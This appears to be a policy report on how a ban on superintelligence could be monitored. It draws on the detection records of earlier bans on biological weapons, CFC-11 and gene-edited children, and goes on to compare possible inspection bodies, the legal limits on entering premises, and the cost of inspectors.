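The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans an entire class of weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine, and the council declined to investigate.

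The Soviet Union was one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, the governments that keep its official text, yet it expanded its weapons programme as the ban came in. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, which suggests that a large secret project would not always leak.

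In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory but could not visit to find out. When Matthew Meselson and colleagues were able to investigate in the early 1990s, they mapped where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had been in a narrow band running south-east from the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown that way on 2 April. The study, published in *Science* in 1994, established 15 years after the accident that the anthrax had come from the laboratory.

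By then an informant had exposed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the work in detail. British and American experts visited four of the sites in January 1991, but their hosts denied everything and kept them away from some equipment. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

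Members then tried to add verification to the convention. From 1995 to 2001 they negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant laboratories, accept some randomly chosen visits and submit to investigations when another member accused them. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected it. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not help to catch cheats, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine laboratory, and that it would expose the secrets of American biotechnology companies and biodefence programmes. European governments had been willing to accept weaker verification than they wanted because they thought regular visits would at least make cheating more awkward. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

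Both American objections apply to AI research. Code for a banned experiment can look like code for a permitted one, and developers are at least as protective of their methods as drug companies are. Mahley had a reasonable point that the visits were weak, but rejecting them meant that there were none.

### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It had 46 signatories and took effect in 1989, but not every country had ratified it until 2009. Lord Clement-Jones wrongly told the Lords that every country signed it within two years, which would have made it a more encouraging precedent.

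Governments report their own production and trade under the Montreal Protocol, and no international inspectors visit their factories. The reports were wrong about CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, and developing countries, the last allowed to produce it, had to stop by 2010.

Scientists can check such reports because CFC-11 lasts for decades and spreads around the world. A year's emissions equal the amount destroyed in the atmosphere minus the fall in the atmospheric total. Around 2010 the atmosphere held very roughly 5.5 million tonnes, and sunlight high in the stratosphere destroys nearly 2% of that a year, or about 100,000 tonnes. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, emissions must have been about 50,000 tonnes. Old refrigerators and buildings leak CFC-11 legally, so emissions should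 shrink slowly as these wear out.

Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in May 2018 that emissions of CFC-11 were rising. They used air samples from remote stations, such as the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii. The concentration of the gas had fallen at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. The gap between the northern and southern hemispheres widened at the same time, which pointed to a source in the north. They estimated that emissions had increased by about 25%, or 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000. They warned that changes in the circulation of the stratosphere could account for up to half of that, but somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

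A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues found where much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions came from. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma measure the air many times a day, and they recorded spikes of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. The researchers used weather data to trace that air to its origin. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. The researchers could not locate the source of the rest because much of the world has no such station nearby.

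Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam manufacturers and reported in July 2018 that 18 companies in ten provinces had admitted using CFC-11, mostly because it was cheap. China tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase.

This is the best detection record of the five bans. The monitoring needed nobody's permission, since the Chinese government could not stop South Korea and Japan from sampling the air that reached them. But detecting the violation took more than five years and locating it took another year, and the method worked only because the stations had been taking measurements long before anyone suspected cheating.

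### Cloning and gene-edited children

Britain and the United States both prevent doctors from creating cloned or gene-edited children, by very different means.

In Britain, a clinic may place in a woman only an embryo that comes from an egg and sperm with unaltered DNA, apart from a licensed exception to prevent mitochondrial disease. Breaking this rule can lead to ten years in prison. Scientists may still study altered embryos for up to 14 days with a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which inspects licensed premises at least every two years. In 2016 the authority allowed a team at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit embryos for research, on condition that the team never implanted them.

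The 14-day limit on embryo research came from a committee under Mary Warnock in 1984, well before anyone could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. Lord Hunt suggested that superintelligence needs the same foresight. But lawmakers could draw two clear lines in embryo research, at a number of days and at transfer to the womb, and nobody has found equivalents in the training of an AI model. The law also needed an urgent fix after the High Court ruled in November 2001 that cloned embryos fell outside the existing Act, which defined an embryo by fertilisation. Parliament passed a separate ban on reproductive cloning within three weeks.

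The United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning, though some states ban it. Since 1996 Congress has barred the use of federal money to create or destroy embryos for research. Since late 2015 it has also forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to spend money reviewing any trial that would use gene-edited embryos to start a pregnancy. Such a trial needs the agency's approval, so the budget rule works as a ban, but Congress has to renew it every year. In most states, privately funded laboratories may edit embryos for research without a licence, so no federal authority has a full list of those that do. Restrictions on public money would do even less to limit superintelligence, because frontier developers mostly use private money.

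The known violation happened in China. On 25 November 2018 Antonio Regalado reported in *MIT Technology Review* that a team led by He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, was recruiting couples to produce gene-edited babies. Regalado had found the plan in documents on a Chinese register of medical trials. The Associated Press, which had been working on the story with He Jiankui's cooperation, then reported that twin girls had already been born. Chinese guidelines had forbidden the procedure since 2003, but no official seems to have noticed. In December 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

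Several American scientists had known about He Jiankui's project. One of them, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018 and objected privately, the Associated Press later reported. Some of the others also tried to talk He out of it, but none of them raised a public alarm. They had no duty to report the project and no obvious authority to report it to. The British draft's reporting channel for whistle-blowers would partly remedy this.

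Nobody has proved that a cloned child exists. The company Clonaid announced one in December 2002 but produced no evidence. Bans on human cloning may have helped prevent it, but cloning is also difficult and few people want it. Chinese scientists reported in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys, and their successful method took 79 embryos and 21 surrogate mothers to produce two healthy infants. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would have to restrain companies that expect to make a lot of money by breaking it.

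### Whether the nuclear comparison holds

Campaigners for a ban often compare superintelligence with nuclear weapons. Lord Markham, a Conservative, told the House of Lords that the comparison weakens their case. Nuclear weapons need huge infrastructure that other countries can see, he said, and North Korea got them anyway. He thought superintelligence would take far fewer resources, so North Korea or even al-Qaeda could build it in secret. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, said that after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, he believed a moratorium would be unenforceable.

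North Korea is a poor example of hiding, since inspectors caught it 14 years before its first nuclear test. Markham also underestimates what frontier training takes today. Scher and colleagues reply that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and developers need thousands of them. At 2025 prices, the 10,000 H100s that could reach the American threshold in a month would cost over $300 million, excluding buildings and electricity. That is probably more than al-Qaeda could afford, but North Korea could pay it. Its hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from a single exchange in February 2025, according to the FBI, though it would still have to smuggle in the chips.

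Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a stronger version of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that the cost is trivial for a state and keeps falling as algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper. The IAEA can still plan its inspections around 25 kilograms of uranium, but a monitoring body for AI would have to keep lowering its limit on compute. Unlike plutonium, a model can also be copied and posted online.

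In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker reviewed the nuclear record and concluded that the problems of verifying large-scale AI development could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed before, but only with preparation. Engineers would have to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a partial verification system early and fill its gaps later.

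The two sides are describing different parts of the problem, because the nuclear comparison is reasonable for hardware but misleading for research. Like an enrichment plant, a cluster of 10,000 chips is large, expensive and dependent on equipment from a few suppliers. A small team with a better training algorithm is more like a Soviet bioweapons researcher, whose work looked harmless from outside and used mostly equipment that a drug company would own. The civilian industry around both resembles the chemical industry, which accepts routine inspections because its products are legal and companies want to keep selling them.

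### What made detection possible

| Ban | Physical trace | Declared sites | Independent data | Few capable actors | Informant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Strong: radioactive material and large plants | Yes | Satellite images and foreign intelligence | Yes | Iranian exiles in 2002 |
| Chemical weapons | Strong after use: residues in victims and soil | Yes | Hospitals and outside laboratories | No, many chemical plants could make them | Former staff, once Assad had fallen |
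| Biological weapons | Weak, except after an accident | No | Very little | Fairly few states, but many laboratories | Pasechnik in 1989 |
| CFC-11 | Very strong: the gas spreads worldwide | Governments report national production | Air sampling stations | No, small factories could make and use it | Chinese manufacturers in 2018 |
| Cloning and gene-edited children | The child's DNA, if anyone tests it | Licensed premises in Britain | A public register of trials | No, many fertility clinics have the basic skills | Several scientists knew but raised no public alarm |
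| Superintelligence | Strong for large training runs, weak for research | Not yet | Chip sales, electricity records and satellite images | Yes, for now | Possible, with legal protection |

Superintelligence research is easier to monitor because there are few developers and chip suppliers. Many people in the field also worry about what they are building, so informants are likely if the law protects them. A chip register like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft would provide the list of declared sites.

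The CFC-11 studies detected a violation by measuring the air over Jeju, but no measurement that an outsider can take without permission shows what an AI company has discovered or what its unreleased models can do. Electricity use and chip sales show only that somebody has the means to train a large model. Governments could start collecting data on both systematically now, since the CFC-11 studies depended on years of measurements from before the violation.

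The earlier bans could also survive late detection. Iraq hid its programme for about a decade, and the Soviet Union hid Biopreparat for about 15 years. CFC-11 emissions rose for more than five years before anybody published the evidence, which will slightly delay the ozone layer's recovery. A banned training run might take only weeks, and if the resulting system could overpower the authorities, a defector who came forward the following year would be too late. Inspectors would therefore have to be at the large sites during training and have the right to enter other sites as soon as they had grounds for suspicion.

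## Who would do the monitoring

Inspectors need an employer and a legal right of access before they can monitor a training run. ControlAI's draft gives the necessary powers to a British minister, while the American bill gives them to a new federal department. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would create an international organisation under the joint control of the United States and China. Most people who examine frontier models today have no such powers and work by invitation.

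### The Home Secretary

Alex Sobel argued in LabourList in 2025 for "a regulatory regime to monitor development and enforce this prohibition". The text ControlAI later drafted creates no regulator. Instead, the Secretary of State, defined in section 36 as the Home Secretary, would designate the suppliers of compute, write the safety rules, send in inspectors and order work to stop.

In practice, civil servants would do most of the monitoring, because English courts have accepted since *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) that they may act in their minister's name. The Home Office is a reasonable choice for finding a secret project, since it already works with the police and MI5. But the government's AI testers work at the AI Security Institute, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

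Section 31 would let the Home Secretary delegate powers to a "public authority" while remaining responsible for how it used them. The delegation covers only Part 4 of the draft, which includes inspections and orders to stop work. Collecting suppliers' returns and setting safety precautions fall under Part 3, so they would stay with the Home Office. The Home Office would therefore hold the data on who was using the chips, while the public authority would decide where to send inspectors. The draft allows rules on sharing information between them but doesn't require any.

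The AI Security Institute may not qualify as a public authority, because it is a directorate with no legal existence apart from its department. The Home Secretary could instead designate the whole department. The draft sets no qualifications for inspectors, so the Home Secretary could also appoint the Institute's staff individually. Section 25 also allows the Home Secretary to bring in outsiders to test an AI system.

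A larger weakness is that the Home Secretary "may" designate suppliers and "may" authorise inspections but does not have to do either. A government could obey the Act for years without inspecting anyone. Section 1 lists "effective monitoring" as one of the Act's purposes, but courts use such clauses mainly to interpret other provisions and would be unlikely to order a minister to hire inspectors. Parliament could set a minimum frequency for inspections, as it has for fertility clinics.

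### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

The American bill's new department would have more specific duties. According to Sanders and Casar, it would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of AI experts would give it independent scientific and technical advice, but their summary does not give the board a vote on the department's decisions.

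The department would work mainly by licensing. Once the pause ended, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would also have to submit a plan before developing a model and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call. Tom's Guide reports that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it.

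Licensing makes the monitoring body's job easier. British inspectors would often need grounds to suspect an offence before they could visit a developer, whereas an American developer would have to describe its project first and wait for an answer. Training an advanced model without a charter would be illegal, whatever the model could do.

The weak point is the time between the plan and the request for approval. A model could turn out far more capable than its developer had planned, and the developer could use it internally for months before asking to release it. The duty to monitor every stage would close this gap only if the department's rules required reports during training or put inspectors on site.

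Companies would have a strong reason to help the department open quickly and end the pause. But an administration that also wanted to end the pause might declare the department fully staffed when it was half empty, so the statute should set a minimum number of qualified inspectors. The Department of Homeland Security opened in January 2003, two months after Congress created it, but it then absorbed 22 existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have far fewer experienced staff to absorb.

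### An international technical body

Scher and colleagues divide their organisation into an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body, which does the daily work. The council appoints the technical body's director-general for a four-year term, renewable once. The director-general oversees divisions for tracking chips, checking what chips are computing, controlling research, combining information and reviewing technical questions, as well as the usual legal and administrative staff.

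The council can act only by consensus, and either member can veto a decision of the technical body. Inspectors representing both countries must also be on site and give written approval before any permitted training run above 10²² FLOP starts, so an American company training a medium-sized model in Virginia would need a Chinese inspector's signature. The inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and either side can refuse the run or demand changes.

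The technical body's staff could read the training code and data under supervision, but inspectors couldn't remove data or storage devices. The technical body could also ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. The draft doesn't specify how many inspectors there would be. A run of 10²² FLOP takes 16 H100s only one to three weeks, so there could be many runs to approve. The director-general could exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, subject to the same vetoes.

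This arrangement spares the United States and China from having to trust a neutral official, but it could fail when one accuses the other. The council must approve challenge inspections, and the consensus rule, read literally, would let China block an inspection of a Chinese data centre and the United States block one in Texas. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes against it.

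Scher and colleagues say their council emulates the board that governs the International Atomic Energy Agency. That board has 35 members and takes votes. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Under a consensus rule, any one of the three opponents could have prevented this. Washington and Beijing probably wouldn't join without a veto. Each would also keep using its own intelligence agencies to monitor compliance, so the other side would at least learn something from a blocked inspection.

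Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, also complicates monitoring because Beijing doesn't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent in the agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though it isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar agreement could let inspectors into TSMC's factories.

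### The bodies that exist now

When asked how the government monitors progress towards superintelligence, British minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in December 2025 that the AI Security Institute's role was "to build an evidence base" on the risks of advanced AI, according to Parallel Parliament. The Institute tests some models before release with their developers' agreement, and would have no legal remedy if a developer refused.

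Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. The Trump administration renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in June 2025. It too relies on agreements with developers. ExecutiveGov reports that a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary process for companies to share frontier models with the government before release. Trump has since announced an AI force under a single official. That official can coordinate agencies but can't give them search powers that Congress hasn't granted.

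Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. It has sent such requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to Forkast, a news site that mainly covers digital assets. If the answers are inadequate, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint outside experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Under Article 93 it can require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

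These powers, like the Act's duty to report incidents, mostly concern models on the market. Articles 91 to 93 also contain no right to enter premises. The AI Office could order a company to stop selling a model in Europe, but probably not to stop training a new one.

Several American schemes rely on private auditors instead. Illinois SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification was to be voluntary, but early versions of the bill gave certified developers some protection against injury lawsuits. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their conduct.

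The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court. Earlier that month Anthropic had pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. METR's review of Anthropic's internal data suggests that evaluators who work alongside staff can learn far more than an auditor who reads a file each year. But these arrangements are voluntary, so a company can end them when they become inconvenient, which is likely to happen when evaluators find a problem.

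| Body or scheme | Demand information | Enter premises | Test unreleased models | Stop work | Impose penalties | Law or consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Secretary, UK draft | Yes | Yes, business premises | Yes | Yes | Probably civil penalties only. Courts do the rest | Law, if passed |
| Department of AI, US bill | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Probably by withdrawing charters. Courts do the rest | Law, if passed |
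| Coalition Technical Body, Scher and colleagues' draft | Yes, for runs above 10²² FLOP | Yes, declared sites | Yes, in monitored runs | Yes, unless the US or China vetoes it | No | Treaty, if countries sign it |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | No | By agreement | No | No | Consent |
| US CAISI | No | No | By agreement | No | No | Consent |
| EU AI Office | Yes | No, under its powers over models | Rarely | Can withdraw a model from the market | Yes | Law |
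| Auditors, Illinois SB 315 | What the audit requires | No power of their own | No power of their own | No | No | Law requires the audit |
| Certifiers, California SB 813 | From applicants | By agreement | By agreement | No, but can revoke a certificate | No | Consent, with a legal reward |
| Auditors, California AB 1405 | No new power | No new power | No new power | No | No | Depends on the audit |
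| Auditors, White House Accord | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | No | No | Consent |
| Embedded evaluators | By agreement | By invitation | By agreement | No | No | Consent |

No existing body can both enter a developer's premises without consent and stop a training run. Contracts could perhaps give private auditors better access, but only a legislature can create a power to stop a run.

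### When inspectors may enter

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an influential case in American law on inspections, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, generally requires a warrant for federal workplace safety inspections. The case began in 1975, when a federal inspector asked to look around the working area of a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused to let him in after learning that nobody had complained.

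The warrant the Court had in mind is fairly easy to get. The agency can show a judge that it chose the business under a neutral plan, such as visiting every data centre above a certain size twice a year, and it doesn't need evidence that the business has broken the law. A department with a register of large clusters should have little trouble writing such a plan. The judge can issue the warrant without telling the business, so the visit can still be a surprise.

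Inspectors may inspect a business without a warrant if it is in a "closely regulated" industry, where owners already expect government oversight. *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a vehicle dismantler's yard, set conditions for this exception. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and warrantless inspections must be necessary for that regulation. The law must also tell owners what to expect and limit when inspectors may come and what they may examine.

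Whether frontier AI would qualify for the exception is uncertain. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to extend it to hotels, noting that it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle dismantling. AI development has no comparable history of inspection. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court observed that if age were the only test, a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify. A company that had accepted a federal charter with detailed inspection rules would also find it hard to argue that it did not expect inspections.

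The department would be unwise to rely on the exception. If a court later rejected it, the department might be unable to use the evidence in a criminal trial, whereas getting an administrative warrant would take only a few hours. The exception would also help little with an unregistered cluster in a warehouse, because the owner has never joined the regulated industry. Investigators looking there for evidence of a crime would normally need a criminal warrant, which requires facts showing that they are reasonably likely to find it.

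*Patel* also limits demands for records. Outside closely regulated industries, a business must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before it can be punished for refusing. A developer with a large cluster could finish a banned run while a judge considered its objection. The law would need to require developers to preserve the records and suspend the disputed run until the judge rules.

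Foreign inspectors would face the same rules. When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required that if an owner refused consent, a routine inspection would need an administrative warrant and a challenge inspection would need a criminal warrant based on probable cause. If the Senate attached the same condition to an AI treaty, an international body would need enough evidence to satisfy an American judge before it could search an undeclared site without the company's consent.

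Under the British draft, an inspector would show evidence of authority instead of a warrant. If an inspection requires reasonable grounds for suspicion, the Home Secretary would decide whether those grounds exist, and no judge would review the decision beforehand.

That could breach Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects business premises as well as homes. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), officials investigating price-fixing had raided 56 construction companies and taken thousands of documents without a court's approval. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because French law gave the officials wide powers with too few safeguards. The Court has since accepted that a thorough judicial review afterwards can make up for the lack of a warrant. Parliament could reduce the risk by guaranteeing such a review in the Act.

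The British draft is also weak when a company refuses to let inspectors in. Section 25 does not authorise force, so an inspector would have to wait outside while the police obtained a search warrant, and staff could delete files in the meantime. Deleting them would be a crime, but staff might still do it because obstruction carries a maximum sentence of two years, while the files could expose them to a life sentence. Britain's Competition Act 1998 is better designed. Its investigators can enter business premises without a warrant, usually after two working days' notice, and can use reasonable force if they have a warrant from a court.

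### Expanding an institute, creating a regulator or licensing auditors

Expanding an existing institute would be quickest, because the AI Security Institute and CAISI already employ people who can test frontier models, and developers know them. The Senate bill S. 2938 would similarly use an existing department, the Department of Energy. According to Congress.wiki, the Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme, and developers that failed to comply would pay at least $1 million a day. The department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has secure buildings, supercomputers and staff with security clearances.

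Companies may tell a research institute things that they would not tell an inspector. When the US Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report their own near misses in the 1970s, it found that they would be more forthcoming with somebody who couldn't take away their licences. Since 1976 NASA has collected the reports instead and removed the pilots' names. If the AI Security Institute gained the power to prosecute, developers' lawyers would probably start vetting what their engineers told it. Legal powers would make up for some of the lost information, but inspectors can't demand documents they don't know about.

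A new regulator would leave the institute free to do research. It would also have one clear duty, whereas the Home Office deals with immigration, policing and terrorism, any of which could take priority over AI inspections. The regulator could work like Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. Nobody may operate a nuclear power station without a licence from that office, and the standard licence conditions let it direct the operator to shut down. A licence for frontier training could require the regulator's consent before a developer moved to the next stage.

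A new regulator would take a long time to start work. Britain's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023 and gave its powers to Ofcom, which had existed for 20 years. Even so, the first duties to deal with illegal content took effect only in March 2025, nearly 17 months later, because Ofcom had to consult on its rules. A regulator that also had to find an office and recruit staff would be unlikely to move faster. The British draft would come into force three months after Royal Assent, so the Home Secretary would have to do the work for at least the first year. The American pause deals with the delay by stopping the companies until the regulator is ready, which places a much heavier burden on them.

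Licensed private auditors would bring in people governments struggle to hire. METR and Irregular already work with frontier developers, and a licensing scheme could attract more firms as demand grew. Auditors could count chips, search through logs and check that someone approved each stage of automated research. They would need much less legal setup than a new department.

A scandal over breast implants shows what can go wrong when a company hires the firm that inspects it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, to check its quality controls, as European law required. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the company had been filling implants with industrial silicone. When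 a patient sued, the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that certification firms had no general duty to make unannounced visits, though they had to act on signs that something was wrong. European law now requires an unannounced visit at least every five years.

TÜV Rheinland checked what its client had prepared for it, as nuclear inspectors had in Iraq before 1991. A developer hiding a banned project would prepare more carefully than an implant manufacturer. Private auditors are therefore better suited to routine checks of declared work than to finding violations. They should have to report any suspicion immediately to a public body that can enter sites without warning. The British draft allows part of this, because the Home Secretary could have a firm like METR test a model while keeping the power to stop its development.

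## What monitoring would cost and who would pay

Somebody has to pay the inspectors for as long as the ban lasts, whether they work for a minister, a new department or an auditing firm. A rich country could easily afford a small inspectorate, but keeping it funded in years without a scandal would be harder. In Britain, a backbencher's bill can't commit public money unless a minister agrees.

### What existing monitors spend

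The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. It had tested more than 30 advanced models by July 2026, according to the annual report of DSIT (2026), the science department that housed it at the time.

Its American counterpart, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

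The table compares both with the EU's AI Office and five older bodies. The older bodies' figures are rounded and date from 2023 to 2025.

| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66m | Over 100 technical staff, plus others | Research and voluntary model tests |
| US CAISSI | $10m | Small, with no permanent director | Voluntary model tests and standards |
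| EU AI Office | No separate budget. About €46.5m to set it up | Over 125 | Enforcing the AI Act, and promoting AI |
| IAEA safeguards | About €150m, plus voluntary payments | About 275 inspectors, plus analysts and technicians | Checking nuclear material at some 1,300 sites |
| Chemical weapons body (OPCW) | About €80m | About 500 | Inspecting chemical plants and weapons |
| Biological weapons support unit | About $2m, including members' meetings | 4 | Organising meetings and collecting members' reports |
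| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $944m | About 2,900 | Licensing and inspecting civilian nuclear sites |
| UK embryology regulator (HFEA) | About £8m | About 75 | Licensing and inspecting fertility clinics |

These budgets reflect what politicians were willing to pay, not how much monitoring a ban would need, and the bodies do different work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews reactor designs as well as inspecting power stations. The IAEA mostly checks records that governments and plant operators pay their own staff to keep. The AI Security Institute's £66 million includes grants to outside researchers but not the full cost of its computing, because it has priority access to public supercomputers that cost more than £1.5 billion.

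Developers' budgets are much larger. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, or $19 million a day, so it spent the equivalent of CAISSI's annual budget about every 13 hours. But a data centre that costs ten times as much doesn't need ten times as many inspectors. Checking 60 random serial numbers takes about the same work in a hall of 10,000 chips as in one of 100,000.

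Salaries are a more useful comparison, because the monitoring body and the developers would be recruiting some of the same people. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. The AI Security Institute has advertised research jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000, and the ordinary American civil service scale ends just below $200,000. Some people will accept less money to do public work, as the Institute's staff have. Congress could also exempt the new department from the scale, as it did the Securities and Exchange Commission and other financial regulators.

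### What 96 inspectors would cost

To see what drives the cost, suppose a country has 50 large data centres and eight frontier developers. These numbers are illustrative.

Teams of four inspectors visit each of 50 data centres every month and stay for three days. That takes 50 × 12 × 4 × 3 = 7,200 inspector-days a year. If each inspector spends 150 days a year in the field, the visits need 48 inspectors.

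Each developer also has six resident inspectors, which adds 48. Six is just enough to keep one inspector on duty day and night, because a year has 8,760 hours and an employee works perhaps 1,500 of them after holidays and training.

The 96 inspectors would cost $38.4 million a year, assuming $400,000 each for pay, pensions, travel and office costs. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

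| Assumption changed | Inspectors | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | $38m |
| Visits every six months | 56 | $22m |
| Teams of two | 72 | $29m |
| 50 field days per inspector | 192 | $77m |
| 18 residents at each developer | 192 | $77m |
| $1 million a head | 96 | $96m |
| Weekly visits | 256 | $102m |
| One inspector always on duty at each data centre, instead of visits | 348 | $139m |
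| 500 data centres | 528 | $211m |

The number of sites and the frequency of visits affect the cost most, because they are multiplied together. With 500 data centres and weekly visits, the country would need 2,128 inspectors at a cost of $851 million, close to the NRC's whole budget. Paying inspectors two and a half times as much is cheaper than visiting ten times as many sites, so a monitoring body should try to limit the number of sites before saving on salaries.

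The limit on training largely determines how often inspectors have to visit. Monthly visits would give them some chance of catching a month-long run at the American bill's threshold, but a run at Scher and colleagues' lower limit could start and finish between visits. Enforcing the lower limit would therefore mean paying for resident inspectors or cameras at the largest sites.

The number of sites also depends on the law. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility, and would initially give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. The country might have thousands of monitored facilities if every university and company with 17 chips became a separate one. The agreement therefore aims to bring chips together in fewer places, which would save inspectors a lot of travel but make owners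 pay to move their chips.

Small sites also need less inspection. If there are 5,000 of them and two inspectors spend one day a year at each, the visits would take 10,000 inspector-days. That would require 67 more inspectors and add $27 million to the cost. Annual visits would be enough for a site with fewer than about 80 chips, because it would need at least a year to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the speed used earlier.

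### What the payroll leaves out

The assumption of 150 field days per inspector is optimistic compared with the IAEA, whose inspectors average only about 50 days a year in the field, including travel, or about 14,000 days in total. They work all over the world and write reports, and some also manage other staff. Inspectors who work in one country should be able to spend more days in the field, but probably not three times as many.

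The IAEA's figures also show that an inspectorate spends heavily on things other than inspectors. Its safeguards budget of about €150 million, which pays for cameras, laboratories and satellite-image analysts, equals about €10,700 for each day in the field. At that rate, the 7,200 inspector-days in the illustration would cost €77 million, or about $90 million, compared with a payroll of $19 million for the 48 visiting inspectors.

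Another comparison is the AI Security Institute, whose budget is about £660,000 for each technical employee. That is $885,000 at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which put £120 million at $161 million. With the same budget per person, 96 inspectors would cost $85 million. Neither comparison is exact, but $100 million a year is more realistic for the illustration than $38 million. That $100 million equals about five days of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024.

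Computing could add a lot to that. Inspectors would need about 2,900 chip-days to repeat 1% of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, which would cost $174,000 if an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour. The same check on a run 50 times larger would cost $8.7 million. A body that permitted runs of that size would need its budget to grow with the developers' budgets. Under a ban that kept runs below 10²⁵ FLOP, these checks would cost little.

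A law can also move some costs to the companies. Section 28 of ControlAI's draft would make a company under inspection provide "such facilities and assistance as are reasonably required". That might include a secure room and the use of its chips. Inspectors would have to check that the company had not tampered with either, so they would still need some equipment of their own.

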